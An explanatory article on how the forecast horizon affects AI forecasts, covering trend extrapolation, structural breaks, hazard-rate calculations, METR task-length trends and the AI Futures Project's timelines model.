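# How the forecast horizon shapes predictions about AI: extending trends or expecting breaks

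## What a forecast horizon is and how AI forecasts are asked for

A forecast horizon is the time between the day someone makes a forecast and the date the forecast is about. In December 2026, a forecast for the end of 2027 has a horizon of about one year, and a forecast for the end of 2040 has a horizon of about fourteen years. Governments, companies and researchers use forecasts of both lengths to plan for artificial intelligence (AI). Forecasters may extend current trends when the date is near and imagine sudden change when it is far. This could be sound reasoning, since more can change in fourteen years than in one, or it could be an effect of the question's wording.

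The Millennium Prize Problems are seven mathematical problems that the Clay Mathematics Institute named in 2000 as the most important unsolved ones. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel how likely AI was to solve one of them, or substantially help to, by 2027, by 2030 and by 2040. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster (someone selected for high accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments), explains his answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*.

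Mayland gave 2% for 2027, mostly because of the question's rules. The question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute says so, and the institute requires at least two years to pass after publication, so a proof would have had to appear by the end of 2025. He gave 80% for 2040, when the waiting period mattered much less. For that forecast, he weighed how long the problems had stood open and a remark by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, that the company might be a year and a half from solving one. He also thought there was a good chance of "super powerful AI" by 2040.

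### Trends and breaks

Trend extrapolation is forecasting by continuing a measured past rate of change. Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis, in the same interview with the Forecasting Research Institute, is a very pure example. Driverless cars provided roughly 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips at the end of 2024, and he started by assuming that this share would double every year. Three doublings give 2.2% for 2027, and six give 17.3% for 2030. Those were his median forecasts, so he used the same method for both years.

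A structural break is a lasting change in the process behind a trend, and it shows up in the data as a jump in level or a change in slope. Suppose an accident led regulators to impose restrictions, growth stopped for a year, and the doubling then resumed. The level would drop, with every later figure half what it would otherwise have been and the 2030 figure at 8.6%. Suppose instead that the share tripled every year from 2027. The slope would change, and the 2030 figure would be about 58%.

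A discontinuity is a type of structural break, a sudden jump well above the earlier trend. Mayland described something close to one when he considered how his forecast might prove too low. He suggested that regulators might take a hands-off approach while Elon Musk turned many existing cars into driverless taxis almost instantly.

Whether a bend in the data counts as a break depends on which curve the forecaster expected. Yearly doubling would carry the driverless share past 100% in 2033, so the doubling has to stop. Mayland expects an S-shaped curve, with a slow start, a steep middle and a levelling off, in which the eventual slowdown is part of the trend. Someone who had fitted a plain exponential would count the same slowdown as a break. The two curves barely differ over two or three years, but over ten years the choice between them largely determines the forecast.

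### Where the forecasts come from

In a forecasting tournament, people answer the same questions and the organisers score their answers as the outcomes become known. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), the organisers asked 169 subject experts and superforecasters 172 questions about threats to humanity. By the time of the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, the outcomes of 38 questions were known.

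An expert panel surveys the same selected people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which posed the Millennium Prize question, has done so about once a month since June 2025. Its first three rounds included 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*).

A survey usually gathers answers once from a larger group. The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) questioned published AI researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports that the 2023 round drew 2,778 respondents, 15% of those invited.

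In a scenario exercise, participants consider what would follow from one or more described futures, often without assigning a probability to any of them. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, suggest that such narrative methods may be especially useful for thinking about breaks from trend. They offer this as a judgement and cite no test of it.

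Long-horizon forecasts are hard to check. LEAP pays its members partly for accuracy, which gives them a reason to report what they believe, but nobody can fully score a forecast for 2040 before then. Murphy and colleagues therefore ask about both near and distant dates, hoping to learn whether people who forecast accurately for the near dates have different views from others about the distant ones.

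### Three ways of putting the question

Forecasters can be asked for the probability of an event by a given date (a fixed-years question) or for the year by which the event reaches a given probability (a fixed-probabilities question). Grace and colleagues used both forms in ESPAI, randomly assigning half the respondents to each. One half gave the chance that AI could do a given task within 10, 20 and 50 years, and the other half gave the number of years until that chance reached 10%, 50% and 90%.

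The same split applied to the survey's best-known question, on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which unaided machines do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The longest fixed horizon for that question was 40 years, because an earlier survey had used that number by mistake and the researchers kept it for consistency.

In principle, the two forms are interchangeable, because each answer is a point on the same curve of probability rising over time. A respondent with a settled view could give either the probability for a given year or the year for a given probability.

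The researchers then fitted a smooth curve, a gamma distribution, to each respondent's three points and averaged the curves. This is a reasonable way to fill the gaps, but Murphy and colleagues point out that curves fitted to estimate answers for earlier dates generally don't allow for discontinuities. For example, a respondent who expected a sharp jump in year 12 would have had no way to show it.

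A conditional forecast assumes that some other event has happened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), LEAP members forecast the cybercrime losses that the FBI would report if AI progressed slowly up to 2030, and if it progressed rapidly. For 2026, the median expert forecast losses of $25 billion with slow progress and $31 billion with rapid progress. For 2031, the forecasts were $46 billion and $70 billion, so the gap grew from about a quarter of the slow-progress figure to about half of it.

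Forecasts over very long horizons can also be conditional. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, LEAP experts put American life expectancy in 2100 at 85 years after slow AI progress and 95 after rapid progress. The scenarios specify whether a break comes by 2030, so forecasters only have to predict the consequences. ESPAI participants were asked what would be true 2 and 30 years after HLMI, so even the starting date of the horizon is unknown.

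People can easily drop the condition when they repeat a conditional forecast. In spring 2026, LEAP asked about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happened, the median year was 2050. Together, these figures imply about a 40% chance of AGI by 2050, not 50%. The 40% is approximate because it comes from multiplying two panel medians.

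### METR's "time horizon" is something else

METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, publishes a "time horizon" for AI models. It measures the length of a task, not the distance to a date, so "task length" is a safer name for it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task duration, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed with a stated reliability.

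*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) estimated that the best models of the time could complete tasks around 110 minutes long with 50% success. It found that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019, perhaps faster since 2024. The length also varies widely with the kind of work. METR (2026) reports figures 40 to 100 times lower for tasks that involve using a computer by sight, and only about two minutes for Claude 4.5 Sonnet on making coffee in the real world.

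A forecast about this measure therefore involves two durations, the forecast horizon and the task length in human working time. In April and May 2026, LEAP members forecast the longest task length, at 80% success, that any model would reach by the end of the year, a horizon of about eight months. The median expert answered 3.4 hours, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. LEAP also asked when the figure would reach eight hours, and the median expert answered 2030.

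### Comparing near and distant probabilities

Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance within 5 years and a 34% chance within 20. The second number is more than three times the first, and it is tempting to conclude that the forecaster expects something to change in between. To check, one needs the annual hazard: the chance that the event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If P1 is the probability by an earlier date t1 and P2 the probability by a later date t2, the hazard between the two dates is

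h = −ln[(1 − P2) / (1 − P1)] / (t2 − t1)

The fraction is the chance that the event stays away through the whole interval, given that it had not happened by the start. Under a constant hazard that chance shrinks by the same factor each year, so taking the logarithm and dividing by the number of years recovers the yearly rate. (Strictly, h is a continuous rate, and the chance within a single year is 1 − e^(−h). For small values the two nearly coincide.)

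If the probability of the event is 10% in the first 5 years, h is −ln(0.9)/5, or about 2.1% a year. If h stays constant, the chance of no event in 20 years is 0.9⁴, or 0.656, so the probability of the event is about 34%. A forecaster who gives 10% for 5 years and 34% for 20 years therefore expects the same risk every year. A cumulative probability can only rise or stay level as the horizon lengthens, so a higher probability at a longer horizon doesn't show that the forecaster reasoned differently about it.

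A sharp change in the hazard may be such a sign. If the same forecaster had said 60% for year 20, the hazard after year 5 would be about 5.4% a year, two and a half times the earlier rate, which would call for an explanation. If the forecaster had said 20%, the hazard would fall to 0.8% a year.

Mayland gave a 2% chance by 2027, 40% by 2030 and 80% by 2040. These figures imply a rate of less than 1% a year until 2027, about 16% a year from 2027 to 2030, and about 11% a year from 2030 to 2040. Much of the jump after 2027 comes from the Clay institute's two-year rule, which all but ruled out the early years whatever AI could do. Without that context, the numbers could look like a forecast of a breakthrough in 2028. A single gamma curve of the kind fitted to ESPAI answers could not reproduce this pattern, because the yearly rate it implies can rise, fall or stay flat but cannot rise and then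 fall.

Conditional forecasts can also mislead. The LEAP experts who assumed AGI before 2100 gave it a 25% chance of arriving before 2039, 50% before 2050 and 75% before 2065. Putting these figures directly into the formula gives a hazard that rises from 3.7% a year in the 2040s to 4.6% after 2050. If the probabilities are first multiplied by the 80% chance that AGI arrives at all, the rates are almost the same, at 2.6% and 2.7%. Most of the apparent rise came from assuming that AGI would arrive before 2100.

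Some forecasters think extending a measured trend is the best policy for any horizon. Others would build a break into a long-range forecast because they think the process behind the trend is unlikely to stay the same for that long. Still others suspect that long-range forecasts depend heavily on how the question is asked.

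## The case for extending the trend at any distance

*What will AI look like in 2030?*, a report by Epoch AI that Google DeepMind commissioned, makes the case for extrapolation at length. Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks the computing power, money and data that go into AI. It asked what would happen if these kept growing at their current rates until 2030. The computers for training a single leading model would then cost more than $100 billion and draw gigawatts of power. They could support a training run of about 10²⁹ operations, which would have taken the largest AI cluster of 2020 over 3,000 years.

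Epoch AI agrees that these figures look extreme, but doesn't think that is a reason to drop the method. Extrapolation has been a strong baseline for a decade, so it wants anyone who predicts a slowdown to name a convincing cause. It considers six:

- More training might stop producing better models, but recent models have improved a lot.
- Training text might run out, but public human writing should last until at least 2027, and developers can generate more data artificially.
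- Electricity might run short, but probably not before 2028, and developers can add solar, batteries and gas or spread a training run over several sites.
- Investors might lose patience, but revenues growing at recent rates would match the $100 billion.
- Companies might turn to better algorithms, but algorithms have been improving all along, and better ones would encourage companies to use more computing power.
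- Companies might move chips from training models to running them, but Epoch AI expects both uses to grow together.

These replies vary in strength. The reply about money supports one extrapolation with another, and the dates for text and electricity both fall before 2030. Sarma and colleagues give a more general reason to trust trends in inputs. They argue that growth in computing power follows from the economics of hardware, and that investment reflects informed bets by people with something to lose.

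Extending trends can lead to bold predictions. In Epoch AI's podcast *AI in 2040*, Jaime Sevilla and Yafah Edelman use current trends to look 15 years ahead and argue that people should expect something "wild" by default. They discuss whether AI will solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers, within five years. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof found with the company's AI, as Understanding AI reported in "An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem". By contrast, Epoch AI had predicted from benchmark trends that by 2030 AI would help mathematicians to formalise sketches of proofs.

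Epoch AI's *What AI can currently do is not the story* offers an explanation for such misses. Extending a trend often works well for tasks AI already does at some minimal level, but it works much worse for tasks it can't yet do at all.

### METR's task-length trend

METR's task lengths give extrapolators a trend in what AI can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* fits a straight line to the logarithm of these lengths, starting at two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019. The line gives a doubling time of 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days.

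METR also tried a straight line through the lengths themselves and a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a definite date, but both fitted worse. It rejected an S-shaped curve because growth had shown no sign of slowing. Without a slowdown in the data, tiny differences between measurements would produce very different estimates of the ceiling.

If the seven-month doubling continued, AI would complete month-long software tasks (167 working hours) by about mid-2029, with an 80% interval roughly two years wide. That interval covers noise in the data but not future changes in the trend or the possibility that the results don't carry over to real work. Kwa and his co-authors say most of their uncertainty comes from those last two.

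A distant forecast depends much more on the growth rate than on today's level. The paper's example starts from o1, a model with a task length of 39 minutes, which is eight doublings short of a month. At 218 days per doubling, the trend reaches a month in 4.8 years. If METR had overstated o1's task length by a factor of two, the date would be 0.6 years later. If the doubling time were twice as long, it would be 4.8 years later. Extrapolators can therefore accept much of the criticism of how METR measures tasks, as long as the growth rate is right.

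Estimates of that rate have changed. The 2025 paper found a doubling time of 143 days, or 4.7 months, when it used only models from 2024. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months for METR's plot before its November 2026 update. For that update, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026), because METR's previous set gave unreliable results above 16 hours. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially.

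Over one year, doubling every seven months multiplies task length by 3.3 and doubling every four months multiplies it by 8, so the faster forecast is about 2.4 times the slower one. Over five years, the multipliers are about 380 and 33,000, and the faster forecast is 86 times the slower one.

### Jumps in past technologies

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made a well-known case for gradual progress in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*. He argued that before anyone builds an AI that does something extremely well, someone will probably have built one that does it slightly worse. When many people compete to improve something, they have usually taken the easy gains already, which leaves less room for a sudden leap.

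History offers a partial test of extending trends. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, updated until 2020) examined 38 technological trends, including ship size, bridge spans and chess programs. It extended each trend from its last data point and measured how many years early the next point arrived. For example, if a measure stood at 600 units, had been growing by 2 units a year, and reached 800 five years later, it made 100 years of progress in 5 years, which is a jump of 95 years. The investigation counted jumps of at least 10 years, called those of at least 100 years large, and called a jump robust if it clearly departed from a well-formed trend.

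AI Impacts found 88 jumps in 20 of the 38 trends it studied, but only 20 of the jumps were robust, and 14 of those were also large. Ten events produced these 14 jumps, including the first transatlantic telegraph and the first nuclear weapons. The nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of the trend in explosive energy per unit of weight. Twelve of the 38 trends (32%) had at least one large, robust jump. The researchers treat this share as an upper bound because they picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps. In a separate count, *A prior for technological discontinuities* found big jumps in 12 of 50 technologies.

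*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) calculates that large, robust jumps occurred at a rate of about 0.1% per trend per year, but accounted for 14% of all progress. A forecaster can safely ignore such jumps when predicting next year, but doing so is riskier over a century.

The details of the study give Christiano some support. Grace found an average of 4.6 jumps in trends that track a single feature of a product, such as a ship's size, and 0.7 in other trends. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship and lost money for years. People can jump ahead on size if they don't care whether the ship makes money. Neither of the two AI trends in the study, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of ten years.

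For AI, though, the ten-year threshold is extremely high. If task length doubles every seven months, a ten-year jump would be a sudden increase of about 145,000-fold. A hundredfold jump would change almost everyone's plans, but it would count as less than four years of progress.

Changes in slope are a bigger problem for extrapolators. Grace saw a fairly sharp change in the rate of progress in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. She calls this a quick observation that needs checking. If it holds up, past technologies give more support to forecasts that assume no huge jump than to those that assume a constant growth rate.

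### How the error grows with the horizon

Forecasters who extend trends can accept that growth rates vary over time and still keep their method, provided they know how large their errors are likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, estimated the likely size of these errors for the costs of 53 technologies. In their model, the logarithm of the cost changes by a fixed amount each year, plus a random shock. The shocks are permanent, so each year's change starts from the previous year's actual cost.

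Suppose a forecaster estimates the yearly change from m years of data and extends it h years ahead. If s² is the variance of the yearly shocks, the variance of the forecast error is

s² (h + h²/m)

The h inside the brackets comes from future shocks. One more arrives each year, so this part grows in proportion to the horizon, and it would remain even if the forecaster knew the true trend exactly. The h²/m comes from error in the slope estimate. That error repeats every year, so its effect on the forecast grows with h and its contribution to the variance grows with h². More data makes the estimate more certain, which is why m is in the denominator.

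Farmer and Lafond add a correction because forecasters have to estimate s too. Measuring errors relative to the estimated s multiplies the expected squared error by (m − 1)/(m − 3), where m is the number of years of data. This factor is 2 with five years of data and about 1.15 with 16.

The table leaves out the correction and gives the typical error (the standard deviation) as a multiple of s.

| Horizon | Typical error, 6 years of data | Typical error, 2 years of data |
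|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 3.0 | 4.2 |
| 10 years | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| 15 years | 7.2 | 11.3 |

The two parts of the variance are equal when the horizon is as long as the data. A forecast for 2040 based on six years of measurements is well past that point, so most of its error comes from uncertainty in the slope.

To test the formula, Farmer and Lafond made 6,391 forecasts from past dates, up to 20 years ahead, using only the data from before each date. The errors grew with the horizon much as predicted, but the squared errors were about twice as large as the simple formula implies. The researchers attribute this to shocks that partly carry over into the following year. There was some evidence that progress was slower than forecast beyond 11 years.

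The measured errors include the effects of structural breaks in the 53 technologies. Farmer and Lafond conclude that breaks happen but aren't large or common enough to make forecasting useless. One weakness is that they had dropped 13 other technologies, including nuclear electricity, because the data didn't show a clear improvement. Someone forecasting the cost of nuclear electricity in 1960 wouldn't have known to exclude it.

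More information about a technology may not improve forecasts much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared forecasts based on time with forecasts based on how much of a product people had made. When one method overshot, the other usually did too, by a similar amount.

Across the 53 technologies, the typical yearly shock was about three quarters of a year's progress. If METR's task lengths for AI behave similarly, a rough calculation suggests that a four-year forecast from six years of data has a typical error of about two years of progress. The 80% interval for month-long tasks would then be around five years wide instead of two. The comparison is loose because most of the 53 technologies were chemicals, but it suggests how much uncertainty the narrower interval leaves out.

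On this view, forecasters should extend the trend to both 2027 and 2040, but give a much wider range for 2040. Farmer and Lafond did this for solar panels. Using 33 years of data, they expected prices to keep falling by about 10% a year, and gave a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013.

### Choosing where the trend starts

Before fitting a trend, a forecaster has to choose where it begins, and critics object that this choice already makes an assumption about breaks. Starting METR's trend in 2019 assumes that nothing fundamental has changed since then, while starting it in 2024 assumes that something changed around that time and that nothing will change again. *Beyond The Last Horizon*, from AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, puts month-long tasks in 2030 if the 2019–2025 trend continues and in 2027 if the 2024–2025 trend does.

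Choosing which trend to extend is hard even for a forecast of about a year. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that task length would reach 24 hours at the end of 2026. The long-run trend implied just under 20 hours, but recent growth might have been faster. In February, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was already about 12 hours.

One reply is to use all the data unless there is a strong reason not to. Farmer and Lafond compared forecasts based on 4, 8, 12 and 16 years of data, and the longest window gave the smallest errors. But their result is an average over many technologies, so it can't rule out a break in any one of them.

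Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) offers a better reply by testing which trends predict later results. Epoch's researchers fitted eight curves, some with a break and some without, to the early data from four measures of AI capability. They checked how well each curve predicted later results, then added a data point and repeated the test. On three measures, including METR's, progress had sped up. The best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, and one for all other models. The reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. On the fourth measure, a set of unusual programming tasks with only five attempts allowed, a single line predicted best.

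This answers the objection for short horizons, but it requires admitting that a break occurred. It doesn't settle the question for long horizons, because Epoch AI tested predictions no more than 12 months ahead, and several other accelerating curves did nearly as well as the pair of lines.

The speed-up may not last. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* suggests that it could come from training models to carry out long sequences of actions. Such training might continue to produce gains, or the gain might have been a one-time event. 80,000 Hours' *Will we have AGI by 2030?* adds that spending on computing power and research can't keep growing at current rates much beyond 2030. Someone who extends the capability trend to 2040 therefore has to explain what would replace that growth.

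### When adoption lags behind capability

Some people expect continuity but think forecasters are extending the wrong trend. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the economic effects to take decades because products can spread only as fast as people and institutions change. Factories needed decades to benefit fully from electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and reorganise the work.

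Epoch AI partly agrees. It expects software engineering to change dramatically by 2030. But because laboratory work and clinical trials take so long, it thinks few if any drugs approved by then will have benefited even from the AI tools available when it made the forecast.

Test tasks also differ from jobs. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* describes a small trial in which outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix problems in METR's code as the people who maintained it. The AI models' results matched what the contractors' times would predict, so METR's task lengths describe how long the work takes a newcomer. In METR's November 2026 update, models had to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Kapoor told MIT Technology Review that he wasn't surprised to see models fall short on open-ended tasks, Newsroom America reports.

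Adoption is probably quickest inside AI companies, which can use their own models immediately. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) reports that METR thinks AI probably drove much of that acceleration, though it lacks decisive evidence. Elsewhere, a forecaster who extends trends can predict fast growth in capability and slower growth in its effects without contradiction. If task length doubles every four months, it grows eightfold in a year, while Mayland's forecast for driverless taxis has their share of trips doubling in the same time.

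## The case for building a break into the forecast

The main reason to expect AI's trends to break is that AI companies use their own models to help build the next ones. Most of the data behind those trends comes from years when people did nearly all the research. If AI takes over a growing share of the research, each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and the growth rate rises. A curve fitted to the earlier years leaves out this feedback, even if it matches the data closely.

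Even a forecaster who is unsure whether the feedback will be strong has reason to build in a possible break, because a modest chance each year adds up to a large one by 2040. The same is true of breaks in the other direction, such as a slowdown in spending on chips.

### How the AI Futures Model arrives at a date

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) tries to calculate dates with the feedback included. Two of the group's forecasters, Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, each choose their own input values. The first milestone is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A reader objected that no company will ever face this choice. AI Futures Project agreed but replied that the alternatives had all seemed worse.

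The calculation starts by extending METR's task lengths until they reach whatever length the forecaster thinks an Automated Coder would need. The model then bends this line in three ways:

- Computing power and research staff may grow more slowly as companies run into limits on chips, energy, money and recruits. This bends the line down.
- AI speeds up AI research, which bends it up.
- Each doubling of task length may be easier than the one before, which also bends it up.

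The second adjustment accounts for feedback. AI that writes code lets a company set up experiments faster, so its algorithms improve sooner and produce AI that can take over more of the coding. Faster coding helps less as experiments wait for computing power, and later progress depends more on what the group calls research taste, the skill of choosing directions and experiments and learning from the results. AI reaches the model's next milestone, the Superhuman AI Researcher, when it matches the best human researcher at this too, and the company then no longer needs human researchers.

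The third adjustment is based on how skills carry over to longer tasks, not on automation. People manage a long project by dividing it into stages, and someone who can do this for a one-year project can probably do it for a ten-year one. AI Futures Project therefore expects AI to need more new skills to get from one-second tasks to one-day tasks than from one-year tasks to 100,000-year tasks. An AI that matched people on tasks of every length would have no finite limit on task length, so the curve should eventually reach infinity.

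Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each later one takes 5% less time than the one before. Three doublings then take 11.4 months, compared with 12 at a constant pace, a difference too small to detect in the data. Twelve doublings take 37 months instead of 48. By month 80, the accelerating curve has passed every finite length, while the constant pace has produced 20 doublings.

In Kokotajlo's December 2025 version, switching to a plain exponential moved the predicted date of the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034. When he also used the faster doubling time of recent years, about four months, the date was 2030. The shape of the curve matters less if the recent pace continues, because the milestone is then much closer.

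The required task length is a guess too. In April 2026 Kokotajlo's median was one year of work and Lifland's was 125 years. Lifland took Kokotajlo's inputs, changed the doubling time from 4 to 4.5 months, and got a date of October 2028. Changing the required length to 125 years moved the date to December 2029. That change adds about seven doublings, which would take 31 months at a constant pace. The date moved by only 14 months because growth speeds up in the model, and the more it speeds up, the less the date depends on the required length.

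### Why the dates moved later and then earlier

When the AI Futures Project published its scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. By January 2026, Kokotajlo's median had moved to December 2030 and Lifland's to January 2035, according to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026). Some newspapers made the change look bigger by comparing a new median with 2027, the year the group had earlier considered most likely.

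Most of the delay came from corrections to the feedback and to the inputs. With typical inputs, the date for a slightly stronger milestone than the Automated Coder moved five years later, from January 2027 to December 2031. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect from automation. In the old model, if AI doubled the speed of software research, software would improve twice as fast forever, even though new ideas get harder to find. The old estimate of how much AI would help before it could do all the coding was also too high, partly because of a bug. Slower growth in computing power and staff added about a year, and so did counting the computing power that experiments need. The remaining year came from other inputs, including 0.6 years because task lengths had grown more slowly than expected.

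Lifland had allowed for mistakes of this kind. In April 2025, his own median for that milestone was 2030, later than the model's median of December 2028.

In 2026 the dates moved earlier, and this time measured progress was the main cause. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. New models had stayed on the fast trend that began in 2024, so both men shortened their estimate of the doubling time, from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5. Kokotajlo also cut the task length he thought necessary from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much.

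In August the group changed its forecasting method, but its forecast dates barely moved. In November METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI. Less than three months earlier, even Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting model had given under a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) now expect the Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development.

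One of their new calculations assumes that research taste keeps improving at its recent rate, without accelerating further, and still reaches the milestone by the end of 2027. The full model, restricted to simulations that match METR's estimate, gives February 2027. Once a break has appeared in the data, extending the trend captures much of its effect, at least for a date this close.

### How a constant hazard changes forecasts with distance

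Forecasters can allow for a break without knowing what will cause it. For example, Kokotajlo mentions in the model's announcement that they could assign a fixed chance per year that new methods will change the slope.

Let k be the annual hazard of a break and h the forecast horizon in years. If k is constant, the chance that the break has come by time t is 1 − e^(−kt). Adding up that chance over every moment from now until the forecast date gives the expected time spent after the break:

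h − (1 − e^(−kh)) / k

The table gives the share of the horizon that a forecaster should expect to fall after the break. With k = 0.2, the expected time after the break is 0.094 years for a one-year horizon, or about 9% of it, and 5.7 years for a ten-year horizon, or 57%.

| Horizon | k = 0.05 | k = 0.1 | k = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2% | 5% | 9% |
| 5 years | 12% | 21% | 37% |
| 10 years | 21% | 37% | 57% |
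| 20 years | 37% | 57% | 75% |

Suppose task length doubles twice a year now and would double four times a year after a break. If the break arrives at a constant rate of k = 0.2 per year, the forecaster should expect 2.2 doublings over the next year, close to the 2 expected from the trend alone. Over ten years, the forecaster should expect 31 doublings instead of 20. The same belief about breaks therefore produces a near forecast that looks like trend extrapolation and a distant one that looks like a bet on a break, without any bias on the forecaster's part.

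The contrast is sharper in median forecasts. At this hazard, the chance of a break reaches 50% after about three and a half years, so the median forecast follows the trend for any date before then and includes a break for any date after. Someone who saw only the one-year and ten-year forecasts might think the forecaster had switched methods.

Next year is always the single most likely year for the break, because the break can come in a later year only if it hasn't happened in any of the years before. Next year can be the most likely year even when there is an 82% chance that the break won't happen then.

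With a constant hazard, the forecast date should also move later as time passes without a break. After a year without one, the median is still three and a half years away, so its date is one year later. A forecaster whose date keeps moving back at this speed isn't necessarily making excuses. Between January 2025 and January 2026, however, Kokotajlo's median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2027 to the end of 2030. The passage of time could explain about one year of that shift at most, and the rest needed other reasons.

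### Answers that can't all be right

The formula doesn't justify answers that imply different hazards for the same years. Suppose a forecaster gives the Automated Coder a 20% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 and a 60% chance by the end of 2030. If it hasn't arrived by the end of 2028, those answers imply a 50% chance that it arrives in the next two years, or a hazard of about 35% a year. If the same forecaster, asked directly for that conditional chance, says 20%, the hazard is about 11% a year. These answers are inconsistent under any theory about AI, however long the horizon.

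In December 2025 Lifland gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. These figures imply a hazard that changes over time, from about 7% a year at first to 12% in the middle period and 3% after that. The rise makes sense if AI is getting closer to the milestone, and the later fall is reasonable because a long wait would suggest that some obstacle is bigger than Lifland had thought.

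Uncertainty about the hazard is enough to produce such a fall. Suppose a forecaster thinks the true hazard is equally likely to be 40% or 5% a year, which gives an average of 22.5%. After five years without the event, the 40% figure is much less credible, and the average falls to about 8%.

AI Futures Project reports that Brendan Halstead, who joined its forecasts in August 2026, gave the Automated Coder a 60% chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80% chance by January 2035. These figures imply that the hazard rate, the rate of arrival given that it hasn't happened yet, falls from about 27% a year before 2030 to 14% a year over the next five years. With his inputs, the model had given 70% and nearly 90%, which he thought too confident. He and his colleagues also assume that development goes as fast as technically possible, so their forecasts don't account for governments stepping in.

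Comparing milestones can reveal contradictions too. A reader of the August post noticed that Kokotajlo's median for the Superhuman AI Researcher was December 2028, while his median for AI that matches top experts at virtually every mental task was November 2028. AI research is a mental task, so the second AI should not arrive before the first. The one-month discrepancy hardly matters, but the same check would catch larger errors.

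### Where the hazard comes from

Critics can fairly object that there is little data on how often breaks occur. The feedback from AI research has no close precedent, and estimates from past technologies vary widely depending on what counts as a break. At the rate Grace found for large, robust jumps, only 0.5% of a ten-year horizon would fall after the break on average, though changes in slope were much more common than such jumps.

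AI Futures Project offers the rule of thumb that a trend will probably last about as long as it already has. METR's trend began in 2019, so the rule gives it even odds of lasting another seven years, which is equivalent to about a 10% chance of breaking each year. The rule is crude, but a forecast that leaves out breaks assumes this chance is zero, which is also a guess and a less justified one.

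For near dates, the guess about k, the yearly rate of a break, matters little. Raising k from 0.05 to 0.2 increases the expected share of a one-year horizon that falls after the break from 2% to 9%. For a ten-year horizon, the share rises from 21% to 57%, so a single confident number for 2036 would hide most of the uncertainty.

Adding detail to a model doesn't remove this problem. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises the AI Futures Model because one input, whether doublings of task length get easier, could move the forecast date for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. The paper suggests that task length is too poorly defined to settle that input, and that more direct measures, such as how much AI speeds up work, would give narrower ranges.

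The group reached a similar view by August. It now gives most weight to coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. The simplest version of the forecast subtracts 1 from the uplift, since an uplift of 1 means no speedup, and assumes that the remainder grows exponentially. Kokotajlo put the current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. The remainder therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, so the Automated Coder would arrive in about May 2028.

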